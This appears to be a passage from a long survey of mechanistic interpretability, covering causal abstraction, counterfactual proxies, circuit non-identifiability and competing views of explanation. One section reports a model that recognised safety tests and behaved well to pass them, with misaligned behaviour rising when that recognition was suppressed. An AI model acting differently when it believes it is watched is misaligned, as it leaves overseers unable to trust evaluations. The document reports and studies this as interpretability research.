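Ordinary runs can sometimes narrow the bounds. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, imagines an educational programme whose average effect is about zero, yet the bounds show that between 12% and 23% of students benefited. A randomised trial alone could not give this lower limit, because equal averages are compatible with nobody benefiting. But suppose half of students would pass if all joined the programme, half would pass if none did, and 62% pass when they choose whether to join. Then at least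 12% of students pass who would have failed without the programme, so they must have joined it and benefited.

For proxies, bounds are mainly useful for rejecting candidates. If the network's results put b between 0.3 and 0.6, a proxy that implies 0.2 is wrong. One that implies 0.5 may be right, but the averages cannot confirm it. A researcher who has the weights of a deterministic network doesn't need bounds, because she can run both interventions on every sampled input and count the outcomes.

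### Counterfactuals about concepts

Users of a model often care more about concepts in a text than about activations. A restaurant owner might ask what rating a model would have predicted for a review if the service had been good. Running the network on the changed review is easy, but someone first has to decide what that review would have said.

CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote for this purpose. Each editor changed what the review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) and tried to leave the rest as it was. If x is the original review, x′ the rewritten one and N the network, the effect of the change is

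e = N(x′) − N(x).

An explanation method has to estimate e from the original review. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect.

*Causal Proxy Models*, a paper that Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published the same year, trains a proxy P directly on such pairs. The training loss has two main parts:

loss = α · D(N(x), P(x)) + β · D(N(x′), P_c(x)),

where D measures the difference between two outputs, α and β are weights, and P_c(x) is the proxy's output on the *original* review with an intervention that represents the changed concept. The first term trains the proxy to match the network on ordinary inputs. The second trains it to predict what the network would output on the rewritten review. In one version, the intervention adds a marker to the input that names the change. In another, it replaces part of the proxy's hidden state with the corresponding part from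 a different review that has the desired value.

These proxies estimated the effects in CEBaB more accurately than earlier explanation methods, and the best of them predicted ratings about as well as the networks they explained. Hand-written edits are rarely available, so Wu and colleagues also trained proxies on approximate pairs, in which a different review with suitable labels replaces the rewritten one. Gat and colleagues (2023) later used a large language model to write the edits.

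This is good evidence that a proxy can learn to predict how a network responds to edited inputs, but weak evidence about the network's internal steps. The loss compares the proxy's output under an intervention only with the network's output on a new text, so the network may have no internal variable for service even if the proxy has one.

The measured effect also depends on who edits the review. Suppose a network predicts 4.2 stars for a review. One editor replaces "friendly staff" with "slow staff", and the prediction falls to 3.5. Another adds a bitter sentence about waiting an hour for the bill, and it falls to 3.1. A proxy that estimates a fall of 0.8 has an error of 0.1 against the first edit and 0.3 against the second. Both edits make the service bad, but neither is the review the customer would have written after bad service. To produce that review, an editor would have to hold fixed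 everything else about the customer, including mood and style, which nobody has recorded.

Concepts that usually change together are also hard to separate. If a restaurant's service tends to be bad when its food is bad, few ordinary reviews will praise one and criticize the other. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts cannot learn a separate feature for sentiment or topic if every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic. Human editors can supply the missing combinations, but only for concepts that someone thought to list.

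### Redundant causes

Even when a researcher can rerun a network exactly, counterfactual tests may not reveal what caused an output. Mueller traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, on which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw made a difference.

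The same thing can happen in a network if two neurons feed a third whose activation levels off, and either one alone can drive it close to its maximum. Ablating only one of them has little effect, as with the two copies of the input bit in the earlier OR example, so a proxy that leaves out both would correctly predict the result of every single-neuron ablation.

Mueller recommends also testing in the opposite direction, by injecting a high activation into a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. If either of two neurons alone can turn on a third, this test reveals the effect of both. It can still miss other effects. Suppose three hidden units each copy the input bit and the output follows the majority. For either input, changing one unit leaves the output the same, but changing any two flips it. Only tests on groups of components can reveal this, and Mueller suggests searching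 for such groups step by step.

He distinguishes simultaneous causes from *preemption*, where one cause stops another from acting, as head P did to head Q in the earlier example. Because Q replaced only part of P's effect, ablating P alone still showed that P mattered. If Q had replaced all of it, the output would not have changed, and the test would have missed both heads.

It is unclear how often simultaneous redundancy hides causes in large models. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks, since researchers can often remove many parts with little loss of performance. But he says components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so ablating each one still makes a measurable difference. In 2024, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several active components were each fully sufficient for the same effect. Small contributions can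 still be left out of an explanation if the researcher keeps only components whose effects exceed some threshold. Mueller warns that this may bias circuits against the kinds of information that networks tend to store redundantly.

### Chains of dependence

A researcher might also overlook that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

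A network can have the same structure. Let H1 and H2 both copy the input A, and let the output be 1 if H1 and H2 are equal. H1 depends on A, and the output depends on H1, because changing H1 alone makes the two units differ. Yet changing A changes both units and leaves the output at 1. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that A affects the output from a correct circuit diagram with arrows from A to H1 and from H1 to the output.

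When B depends on A and C depends on B, C also depends on A if B lies on every path from A to C and A can make B take any of its possible values. Mueller doubts that individual neurons or attention heads often meet these conditions, because there are usually many paths around them. The full residual stream comes closer to meeting them, but it is much harder to interpret. He recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects, unless further tests support a broader claim.

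This affects which components a proxy should include. Many methods for finding circuits keep a component only if changing it alters the final output, which can exclude the steps that produced an important intermediate result. Mueller examined an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence but no connections into that feature, so it did not show how the network computed the feature.

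Mueller repeated the search with the activation of that feature as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. A parallel chain went from features for commas in general to features for commas within lists of numbers. The circuit also contained features for a citation format that was common in the test texts. Adding every local dependence of this kind would soon make the circuit too large to read, so he suggests using more varied texts to filter out the parts that matter only for a few inputs.

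## Small networks in which every circuit can be tested

In a network with only a few neurons, a researcher can test every possible circuit, so an incomplete search cannot explain why several pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to test whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability ever single out one explanation. It defines an explanation as an algorithm together with its location in the network. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. When incompatible explanations satisfy the criteria equally well, the behaviour's explanation is *non-identifiable*.

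### Four exhaustive searches

Méloux and colleagues' first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. Some researchers start with a circuit and then work out what its parts do, while others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively at both steps of each approach, except that they tried only two algorithms in this example.

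| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Correct output on every input when run alone | 85 |
| Ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates | Gates fit the activations on every input | about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | both of those tried |
| Locations for these algorithms | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | 159 |

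The first two rows alone give 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for one algorithm. The counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

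They could not enumerate the circuits of a larger network, so they looked for a counterexample instead. They trained a network with narrow final layers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched only those layers, using the activations that real images produced. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the whole earlier part of the network, so the full network also has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

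### How different the explanations are

Many of these explanations differ very little. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which includes a neuron whose activation is high on (0,0), medium on (0,1) and (1,0), and low on (1,1). Interpreting this neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. The neuron is NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, if the threshold is high, and NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, if the threshold is low.

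Fixing the thresholds does not fully determine the gates. The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. Interpretations in the same group assign each neuron the same value on any given input, and differ only in what some gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. For example, let P and Q be the two neurons that feed the output. One interpretation describes the output as NOT P, and another describes it as Q AND NOT P. These disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces.

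The XOR network and its rival with the rule H1 XOR H2 differ in the same way, and an intervention that forces the missing combination can tell them apart. The circuit and gate tests use only ordinary inputs, so the very large counts mostly reflect how many candidates observational (level-1) evidence cannot rule out.

The search that starts with algorithms uses interchange interventions, which are level-2 evidence, and it leaves far fewer candidates. In the second network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed, with 12 locations between them. Even these overlap. The formulas

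NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B) and NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

fit the same neurons, and the only difference is which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The remaining two formulas are related in the same way. If we count each pair once, two algorithms and six locations remain. One of these algorithms computes XOR and then combines it with A OR B, which never changes the result, so few people would prefer it. But the other still fits in two places, since either of two neurons can supply A OR B. Interventions reduced the ambiguity a great deal without removing it.

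### When the simplest explanation is wrong

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that in some networks no preference for simplicity could single out one explanation.

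The proof again uses the network in which A and B both copy the input X and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match this network's outputs. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. Swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two units alike must give {A} and {B} the same score.

The circuit ruled out by a preference for simplicity is the only one that predicts the output correctly under both do(A = 1) and do(B = 1), because each smaller circuit leaves out one of the two units. Adding questions to a test can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly. We know which questions to add for this network, but in a large one, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and the appendix describes finding interventions that distinguish them as an open problem.

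Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses to non-identifiability. A researcher could accept many explanations, if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. She could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify every omission with a causal test, as the theory of causal abstraction does. She could also check each explanation against several criteria. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, and compare the situation to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

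### Two circuits that ordinary inputs cannot separate

A series of forum posts from 2026 reports an experiment that applies several criteria in turn to the same small network. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR. Its neurons use *tanh*, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its output is a logit, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The experimenters enumerated the circuits by choosing which neurons to keep and then which connections between them.

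As in the earlier work, several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of these circuits were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so size was not enough to choose between them. The experimenters simplified the comparison by keeping only the most complete set of connections for each choice of neurons. The two leading candidates were labelled #34 and #44 in the enumeration.

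The experimenters then tried to separate the two leading circuits, #34 and #44, with a wider range of inputs. When they added random noise to the inputs, all the circuits began to disagree with the network, but these two remained close to each other. Near the input (0,0), the logits of #44 seemed to follow the network's more closely, but #34 gave the same final answer as the network more often, so the choice between them depended on whether one compared logits or answers. The experimenters also tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the right answer is still 1, but these did not separate the two circuits either.

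### Training with and without noise

The network in these tests had learned from inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2 added to each 0 or 1. The experimenters also trained a version with almost no noise (σ = 0.001). Both versions compute XOR correctly on the four clean inputs, but the tests on ordinary and unusual inputs ranked their circuits differently.

With almost no noise, the differences between circuits were larger but inconsistent. Circuit #44 was more robust to noise than circuit #47 but did worse on inputs far outside the training range. Under some kinds of noise, a circuit gave the right answer more often than the full network.

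The likely reason is that training with σ = 0.001 constrains the network only at four points. Many functions pass through those points, and which one the network learns depends on its initial weights and the course of training. With σ = 0.2, the training inputs cover a broad area around each point. Fewer than 1% of the noisy zeros exceed one half, so the labels are still almost always right, and the network has to learn roughly where the output should change from 0 to 1. Its circuits also followed this boundary fairly closely, whereas those from training with σ = 0.001 differed greatly away from the four points.

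A circuit consists of part of the network's weights, and training never required that part to work alone. Its behavior on unfamiliar inputs is therefore partly accidental, especially where training did not constrain the full network either. A ranking of circuits based on such inputs may depend more on these accidents than on which circuit the network uses.

The experimenters suggest that tests on inputs and outputs are more reliable when the network has learned the task well. This is plausible, but they compared only one network at each noise level. Méloux and colleagues tested the effect of noise on many networks, with mixed results. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, which fits the idea that noise makes circuits easier to tell apart. But the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total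 number of explanations increased.

### Interventions inside and outside the circuit

The experimenters next changed the activations of individual neurons in the network trained with σ = 0.2. For a neuron inside the circuit, they made the same change in the network and in the circuit and compared the effects. For a neuron outside the circuit, they changed only the network and checked whether its output stayed the same, since leaving a neuron out implies that it doesn't matter for the behaviour. They ran both tests with values in the neuron's normal range and with values far beyond it.

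| Neuron changed | Values in the normal range | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | #34 slightly closer to the network than #44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Both circuits pass | All circuits fail |

Circuit #34 had the better average over the four conditions, but it was clearly better only under normal changes inside the circuit, and the other three conditions hardly distinguish the two circuits. The average weights all four equally, and a different weighting would change the size of the lead, so the separate results are more informative.

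If we force a neuron in the first layer to an extreme value, the neurons that take it as input reach the flat part of the tanh curve. The network and the circuit then give similar results whether or not they work in the same way, so passing this test is weak evidence that they do.

Failing the test outside the circuit means almost as little. The output logit is a weighted sum of the second-layer neurons, so any neuron with a nonzero weight can change the answer if we force it far enough, even one that contributes almost nothing on real inputs. A circuit that leaves out such a neuron will fail the test.

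The experimenters conclude that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network is less clean than researchers assume. That is true for extreme values, but they found little effect from outside the circuit when values stayed in the normal range. As with the choice of ablation, the result depends on which values the researcher allows.

### Four patching scores

The final test treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. The experimenters run the network on two inputs, one for a *clean* run and one for a *corrupted* run. They then copy activations from one run into the other, either for all the neurons in the circuit or for all those outside it, and check whether the network produces the clean run's output. Copying in both directions for each set of neurons gives four scores.

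| Score | Input | Neurons replaced | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The clean output appears |
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Everything outside, with clean values | The clean output does not appear |
| Independence | Clean | Everything outside, with corrupted values | The clean output remains |

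Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit #34 had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score.

Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, while necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. The scores in each pair would be equal if every neuron were forced to its assigned value. They presumably differ because the neurons that are not replaced can change in response to those that are.

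For example, suppose P and Q both copy an input bit, R = P OR Q, and the output copies R. The circuit {P, R} gives the right output on both inputs when Q is set to 0. Replacing the circuit's activations sets R directly, and R alone determines the output, so the circuit also has perfect sufficiency and necessity, whatever Q computes.

To test independence, we use a clean run on 0 and a corrupted run on 1. We run the network on 0 and set Q to 1. This changes R to 1, and the output no longer matches the clean output of 0, so the circuit fails. When we swap the runs, it passes. Its independence score is therefore 50%, and its completeness score is 50% for a similar reason. Both scores are below 100% because a neuron outside the circuit can still influence a neuron inside it.

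Adding Q to the circuit would raise both scores to 100%, because nothing would be left outside the circuit to replace. For the same reason, the full network always has perfect completeness and independence. Larger circuits therefore have an advantage on these two scores, so a fair comparison should report the size of each circuit.

The experimenters present the four scores as counterfactual tests and conclude that counterfactuals distinguish circuits better than interventions do. But each test is an interchange intervention on a group of neurons, which Joshi and colleagues would place at level 2, and the experimenters compare averages over runs instead of individual results. The four tests probably distinguished circuits better because they replaced all the neurons outside the circuit together, using values from real inputs, whereas the earlier tests changed neurons individually. Mueller's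 work on redundant causes gives a reason to expect this, since some effects appear only when a group changes together.

The scores also come from only four inputs, which give 12 ordered pairs of different inputs. One or two pairs could therefore determine which circuit scores best. Repeating the experiment on many trained networks would show whether completeness and independence usually identify one choice of neurons.

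### Ties between sets of connections

Circuit #34 specifies which neurons matter, but several ways of connecting them give the right answer on all four inputs. These variants all had the same four scores.

This tie seems to follow from the design of the test. The patches replace the activations of neurons in the full network, which keeps all its connections. Two circuits with the same neurons therefore lead to the same patches and results, even if their connections differ. The tie is not evidence that the variants explain the network equally well.

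The experimenters suggest analysing the weights instead of the activations. A less drastic option is to intervene on individual connections. If neuron P feeds both R and S, one can give R the value of P from another run while S still receives the original value. This tests the connection from P to R separately from the one to S. Methods that search for circuits by ablating connections already do something similar, so such a test might break the tie.

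### Exhaustive tests in language models

Results from networks with four or six hidden neurons may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that many different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. If the network's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences in output don't change it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The proof covers only outputs and doesn't establish whether such circuits would respond alike to interventions.

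Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to real language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have only 4,096 subsets. He tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that require an intermediate step. In one, the model must identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer "Scar". He then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on a simpler question whose answer is "Simba".

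This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the answer on its own.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's original answer led the other answer by a small margin (13 of 15 cases) than by a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results. No alternative was found in the other 11 cases, but some may still exist, because the search covered only 12 of many thousands of neurons. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also often weakened the original answer, so part of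 the effect was disruption.

Having several circuits would matter less if they all performed the same computation. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs for a fixed task and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the choices made in the analysis instead, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Counting distinct circuits is therefore not enough to tell how serious the ambiguity is.

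## When mechanistic faithfulness requires a match at all three levels

The case for requiring agreement at all three levels is a short argument.

1. A mechanistic claim about a network is a claim about what would happen if parts of the network changed.
2. Ordinary inputs leave open what would happen if parts changed.
3. The average effect of a change leaves open what the change would do in an individual case.
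4. So a proxy has to match the network at every level that the claim concerns.

The conclusion requires agreement at all three levels only when the claim concerns all three, and many claims about networks are narrower than that.

| Claim | What the proxy has to get right | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is decodable from layer 12 | How activations and refusals go together on ordinary prompts | 1 |
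| Suppressing this feature lowers the refusal rate | The refusal rate with and without the change | 1 and 2 |
| This jailbreak worked because the feature stayed off | What the model would have done on this prompt had the feature been on | 3 |
| The model decides whether to refuse by this algorithm | All of the above, for every step of the algorithm | 1, 2 and 3 |

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits the way researchers talk. Joshi and colleagues point out that anyone who describes a circuit as computing a function, or a feature as controlling a capability, makes a claim about causal influence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include causation in their definition of the field, counting an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to real entities, could turn out to be false, and traces a causal chain without gaps, which a successful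 probe doesn't provide.

However, changing parts one at a time can miss redundant components, as in the cases Mueller discusses, so the first premise is true only if "parts" includes groups of parts.

A mechanistic claim usually also covers what the parts do when nobody intervenes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property of the input. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, inserting it into a run on another input must make the network more likely to treat that input as having the property. The first condition is at level 1 and the other two are at level 2, so even a modest claim about what a component represents involves both levels.

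The rival to the XOR network, with its rule H1 XOR H2, proves the second premise because it matches every activation on every input but gives wrong answers when H1 is forced to 1. Matching activations can still be strong evidence for an explanation, even though it isn't proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this by adapting the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend belief in scientific theories. He argued that our best theories are probably close to the truth, because their successful predictions would otherwise be a miracle. Similarly, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong.

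But the rival doesn't need luck to succeed on ordinary inputs, because it differs from the network only in a state that no input produces. The no-miracles argument is more convincing when the successful predictions are of a new kind. If a researcher fits a proxy to ordinary activations and it then predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it, luck is a much less plausible explanation. The argument is therefore a reason to run interventional tests rather than skip them.

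The third premise is true of averages, as the two coin systems showed, but false of a complete set of results for each input from a deterministic network, because interventional agreement (level 2) and counterfactual agreement (level 3) are then equivalent. A researcher who compares the network and its proxy input by input is therefore already testing level 3, unless the model samples its words at random and she cannot reuse the same random draws.

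### What agreement at level 3 already includes

Exact agreement at level 3 guarantees agreement at levels 1 and 2, so requiring a match at "all three levels" is redundant as a matter of definition. This also holds for approximate agreement. If the joint distributions of actual and altered results in the two systems are within a total variation distance of 3%, then so are the separate distributions of the actual results and of the altered results.

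But no one can measure the whole of level 3 for a large network. Suppose jailbreaks make up 1% of prompts. For every jailbreak, a researcher checks what the network and its proxy would each have done if a certain feature had been on. The proxy could pass all these tests and still disagree with the network on the other 99% of prompts. Her results are at level 3, but they cover only a small part of it, so they don't establish agreement at level 1.

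Separate results also make it easier to find what is wrong with a proxy. The larger cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained were better at reproducing outputs but worse at predicting the effects of perturbations. In a combined score, the improvement could have cancelled out the decline.

### Declaring the interventions

A more serious objection is that the requirement is too strong, because the only proxy that matches a network under every possible intervention might be the network itself. A proxy is useful because it leaves things out, and whatever it leaves out will matter under some intervention. In the small tanh network, for example, every circuit failed when the experimenters set neurons outside it to extreme values.

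This is nearly true of trained networks, but a simpler proxy can sometimes stay correct under interventions. In the XOR network, the output depends only on the difference between the two hidden units, so a proxy can replace both units with that difference and still give the right output whatever values the two are set to together. Large networks allow few such simplifications, because a large enough change to almost any component will alter the output.

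The usual reply is to specify a set of interventions and require agreement only within it. For example, "The model follows this algorithm when we swap activations between arithmetic prompts" is a definite claim that a test can refute, even if the algorithm fails under larger changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend a demanding idea of faithfulness, accept a similar restriction. They cite the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. In their view, guarantees about a critical system require a more precise explanation than roughly steering a model in one direction.

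A researcher could abuse this freedom by leaving out the interventions that her favourite proxy fails. For example, the exclusion that makes the counting proxy an exact abstraction of the XOR network would also hide the rival's error. It is better to choose the family based on how people will use the proxy, and to declare it before seeing the results. If engineers will rely on the proxy when they edit H1, the family has to include changes to H1, even if ordinary inputs rarely produce the resulting states.

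### Two inputs that are always equal

The requirement can also look too weak. A proxy for the XOR network could have no hidden units, only the variables A, B and Y and the rule Y = A XOR B. It would agree with the network at all three levels on every question about these variables, but it would not show how the network computes XOR. Agreement at all three levels therefore supports a mechanistic claim only if the proxy has a variable for each step that the claim describes.

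An online forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a harder example, in which the proxy does have an intermediate variable. The network has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate unit X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 and another unit, X4, have no effect on the output. The network receives only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

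The proxy is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The alignment map matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, as expected, but it matches Y1 to X2, the input that has no effect.

| Input | Change to the network | Network's output | Proxy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | X3 forced to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | X3 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | X2 forced to 1 | 0 | 1 |
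| (1,1) | X2 forced to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The post's definition of a valid abstraction covers interventions on the intermediate variable but not on the inputs, so the proxy only has to pass the tests in the first four rows, and it does. The network is deterministic, so the proxy also answers the corresponding counterfactual questions correctly. Yet anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that X2 produces the output. On the input (1,0), the proxy predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The post argues that this is a fundamental limit of causal abstraction, because the purpose of mechanistic interpretability is to learn how an algorithm works and use that knowledge to predict what it will do on new inputs.

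One commenter replied that causal models always depend on assumptions about their inputs. For any proxy that is valid on a given set of inputs, the commenter constructed another network that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on a new one. No test on the original inputs could exclude that network. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle is mainly that the proxy misrepresents the mechanism even on (0,0) and (1,1). Its failure on (1,0) only makes the mistake visible.

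Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, since networks often learn shortcuts that work in typical cases. On this view, the proxy should come with the explicit condition that X1 equals X2. The author answered that the condition would make the proxy's predictions correct but would not make the proxy a good explanation of the mechanism.

The author seems right about that, but the condition also changes which claims the proxy supports. As long as X1 and X2 are equal, a map that reads Y1 from X1 and one that reads it from X2 always give the same value, so they are the same map. With the condition attached, the proxy supports only the claim that the output copies the inputs' shared value. Saying that the output copies X2 in particular implies that it would follow X2 if X2 changed and X1 did not. Anyone who makes that claim has to include this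 change in the declared family, and the last two rows of the table show that the claim is false.

The author doubts the puzzle has an easy fix. Forcing the inputs separately is easy in a network this small. In a language model, two properties of a text may go together so reliably that separating them produces text unlike anything in the training data. The model's response to such text may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

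### Four views of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, expressed in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation*, and a proxy is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this explanation. A proxy can therefore be wrong about a network even if it predicts all the outputs. Their claim that the ur-explanation is unique is harder to accept. They rely on the no-miracles argument, which shows at most that a successful explanation is roughly true. When several incompatible explanations are equally successful, as in the small networks where researchers could test every circuit, the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them.

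On the second view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. Geiger and colleagues describe the aim as finding "faithful simplifications" of low-level details that we already know. A network can implement several algorithms at once. The XOR network implements one that uses both hidden units and a coarser, compatible one that uses only their difference. The view has a problem when incompatible algorithms also qualify, which the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows can happen if the alignment map is unrestricted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that anyone who wants to recover a network's one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, though it does not reject the belief that the network runs one.

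Joshi and colleagues set no single standard. They ask which explanations fit the evidence equally well, and whether the differences between those explanations matter for the task. They suggest that classifying inputs only requires recovering a network's features up to an affine transformation, which may mix the features but keeps any two linearly separable classes separable. Steering a concept requires finding the right group of dimensions, but not the individual features within it. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual features. A researcher can therefore go wrong by using evidence from too low a level, or by using evidence from the right level that still fits several explanations.

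The fourth view is that usefulness is enough. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to testing its methods on measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests for misaligned behaviour had found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test. Nanda notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

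The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 improving by measures such as reconstruction error. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a lower error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it had to be for any given use. The team learned more from testing the specific prediction that probes built on autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

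Joshi and colleagues use the same kind of failure to argue for the opposite conclusion. They say success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail at the goal. The training data for those probes did not determine which features should generalise, so the failure was predictable. They accept that researchers can do useful exploratory work without such guarantees, but think people who deploy a model in a risky setting need to know why a method works and when it will stop working.

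The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The steering experiment is an interventional test, and the researchers drew a causal conclusion from it, that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. That inference would fail if subtracting any direction of the same size made the model behave worse, so an experimenter would need to try unrelated directions too. The pragmatists are right that this claim did not require a proxy that matches the model at every step, and they don't claim that more ambitious work is useless. One commenter still objected that asking for a practical justification in advance would have ruled out the work of Newton and Darwin.

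These accounts still differ on the rival to the XOR network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably call it unfaithful because its causal structure is wrong, although it passes their formal definition, which compares only activations on ordinary data. In the theory of causal abstraction, it fails if the declared family of interventions includes one that produces H1 = 1 with H2 = 0. Joshi and colleagues would accept it as support for level-1 claims only. A pragmatist would object only if a task depended on the state where the rules differ.

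### One score for many kinds of question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a framework in which these disagreements become choices that a researcher has to declare. An interpretability task has three ingredients:

- μ, a distribution over the causal questions that the explanation should answer;
- 𝓔, the set of admissible explanations, such as all the circuits in a network or all linear probes;
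- D, a measure of how far an answer is from the truth.

The *surrogate risk* of an explanation e is the expected error L_μ(e) from the first section, which averages D over questions drawn from μ. The best explanation is the one in 𝓔 with the lowest risk. If even the lowest risk is high, no explanation in 𝓔 describes the network well, and the researcher needs a different 𝓔. If several explanations share the lowest risk, the task is not identifiable, and she should report all of them.

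Familiar scores are special cases of this risk. For a linear probe, μ contains only observational questions, 𝓔 contains linear classifiers, and D is the classification error. For interchange intervention accuracy, μ gives every swap equal weight, 𝓔 contains the possible alignments, and D is 0 for a matching output and 1 otherwise. The accuracy is then 1 minus the risk, so the rival's score of 15/16 on swaps of H1 corresponds to a risk of 1/16.

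The choice of μ can decide which proxy looks better. In a hypothetical example, proxy P gives wrong answers to 2% of observational questions, 10% of interventional questions and 40% of counterfactual questions, while proxy Q gives wrong answers to 8% of each.

| Weights on levels 1, 2 and 3 | Risk of P | Risk of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 5.1% | 8% |
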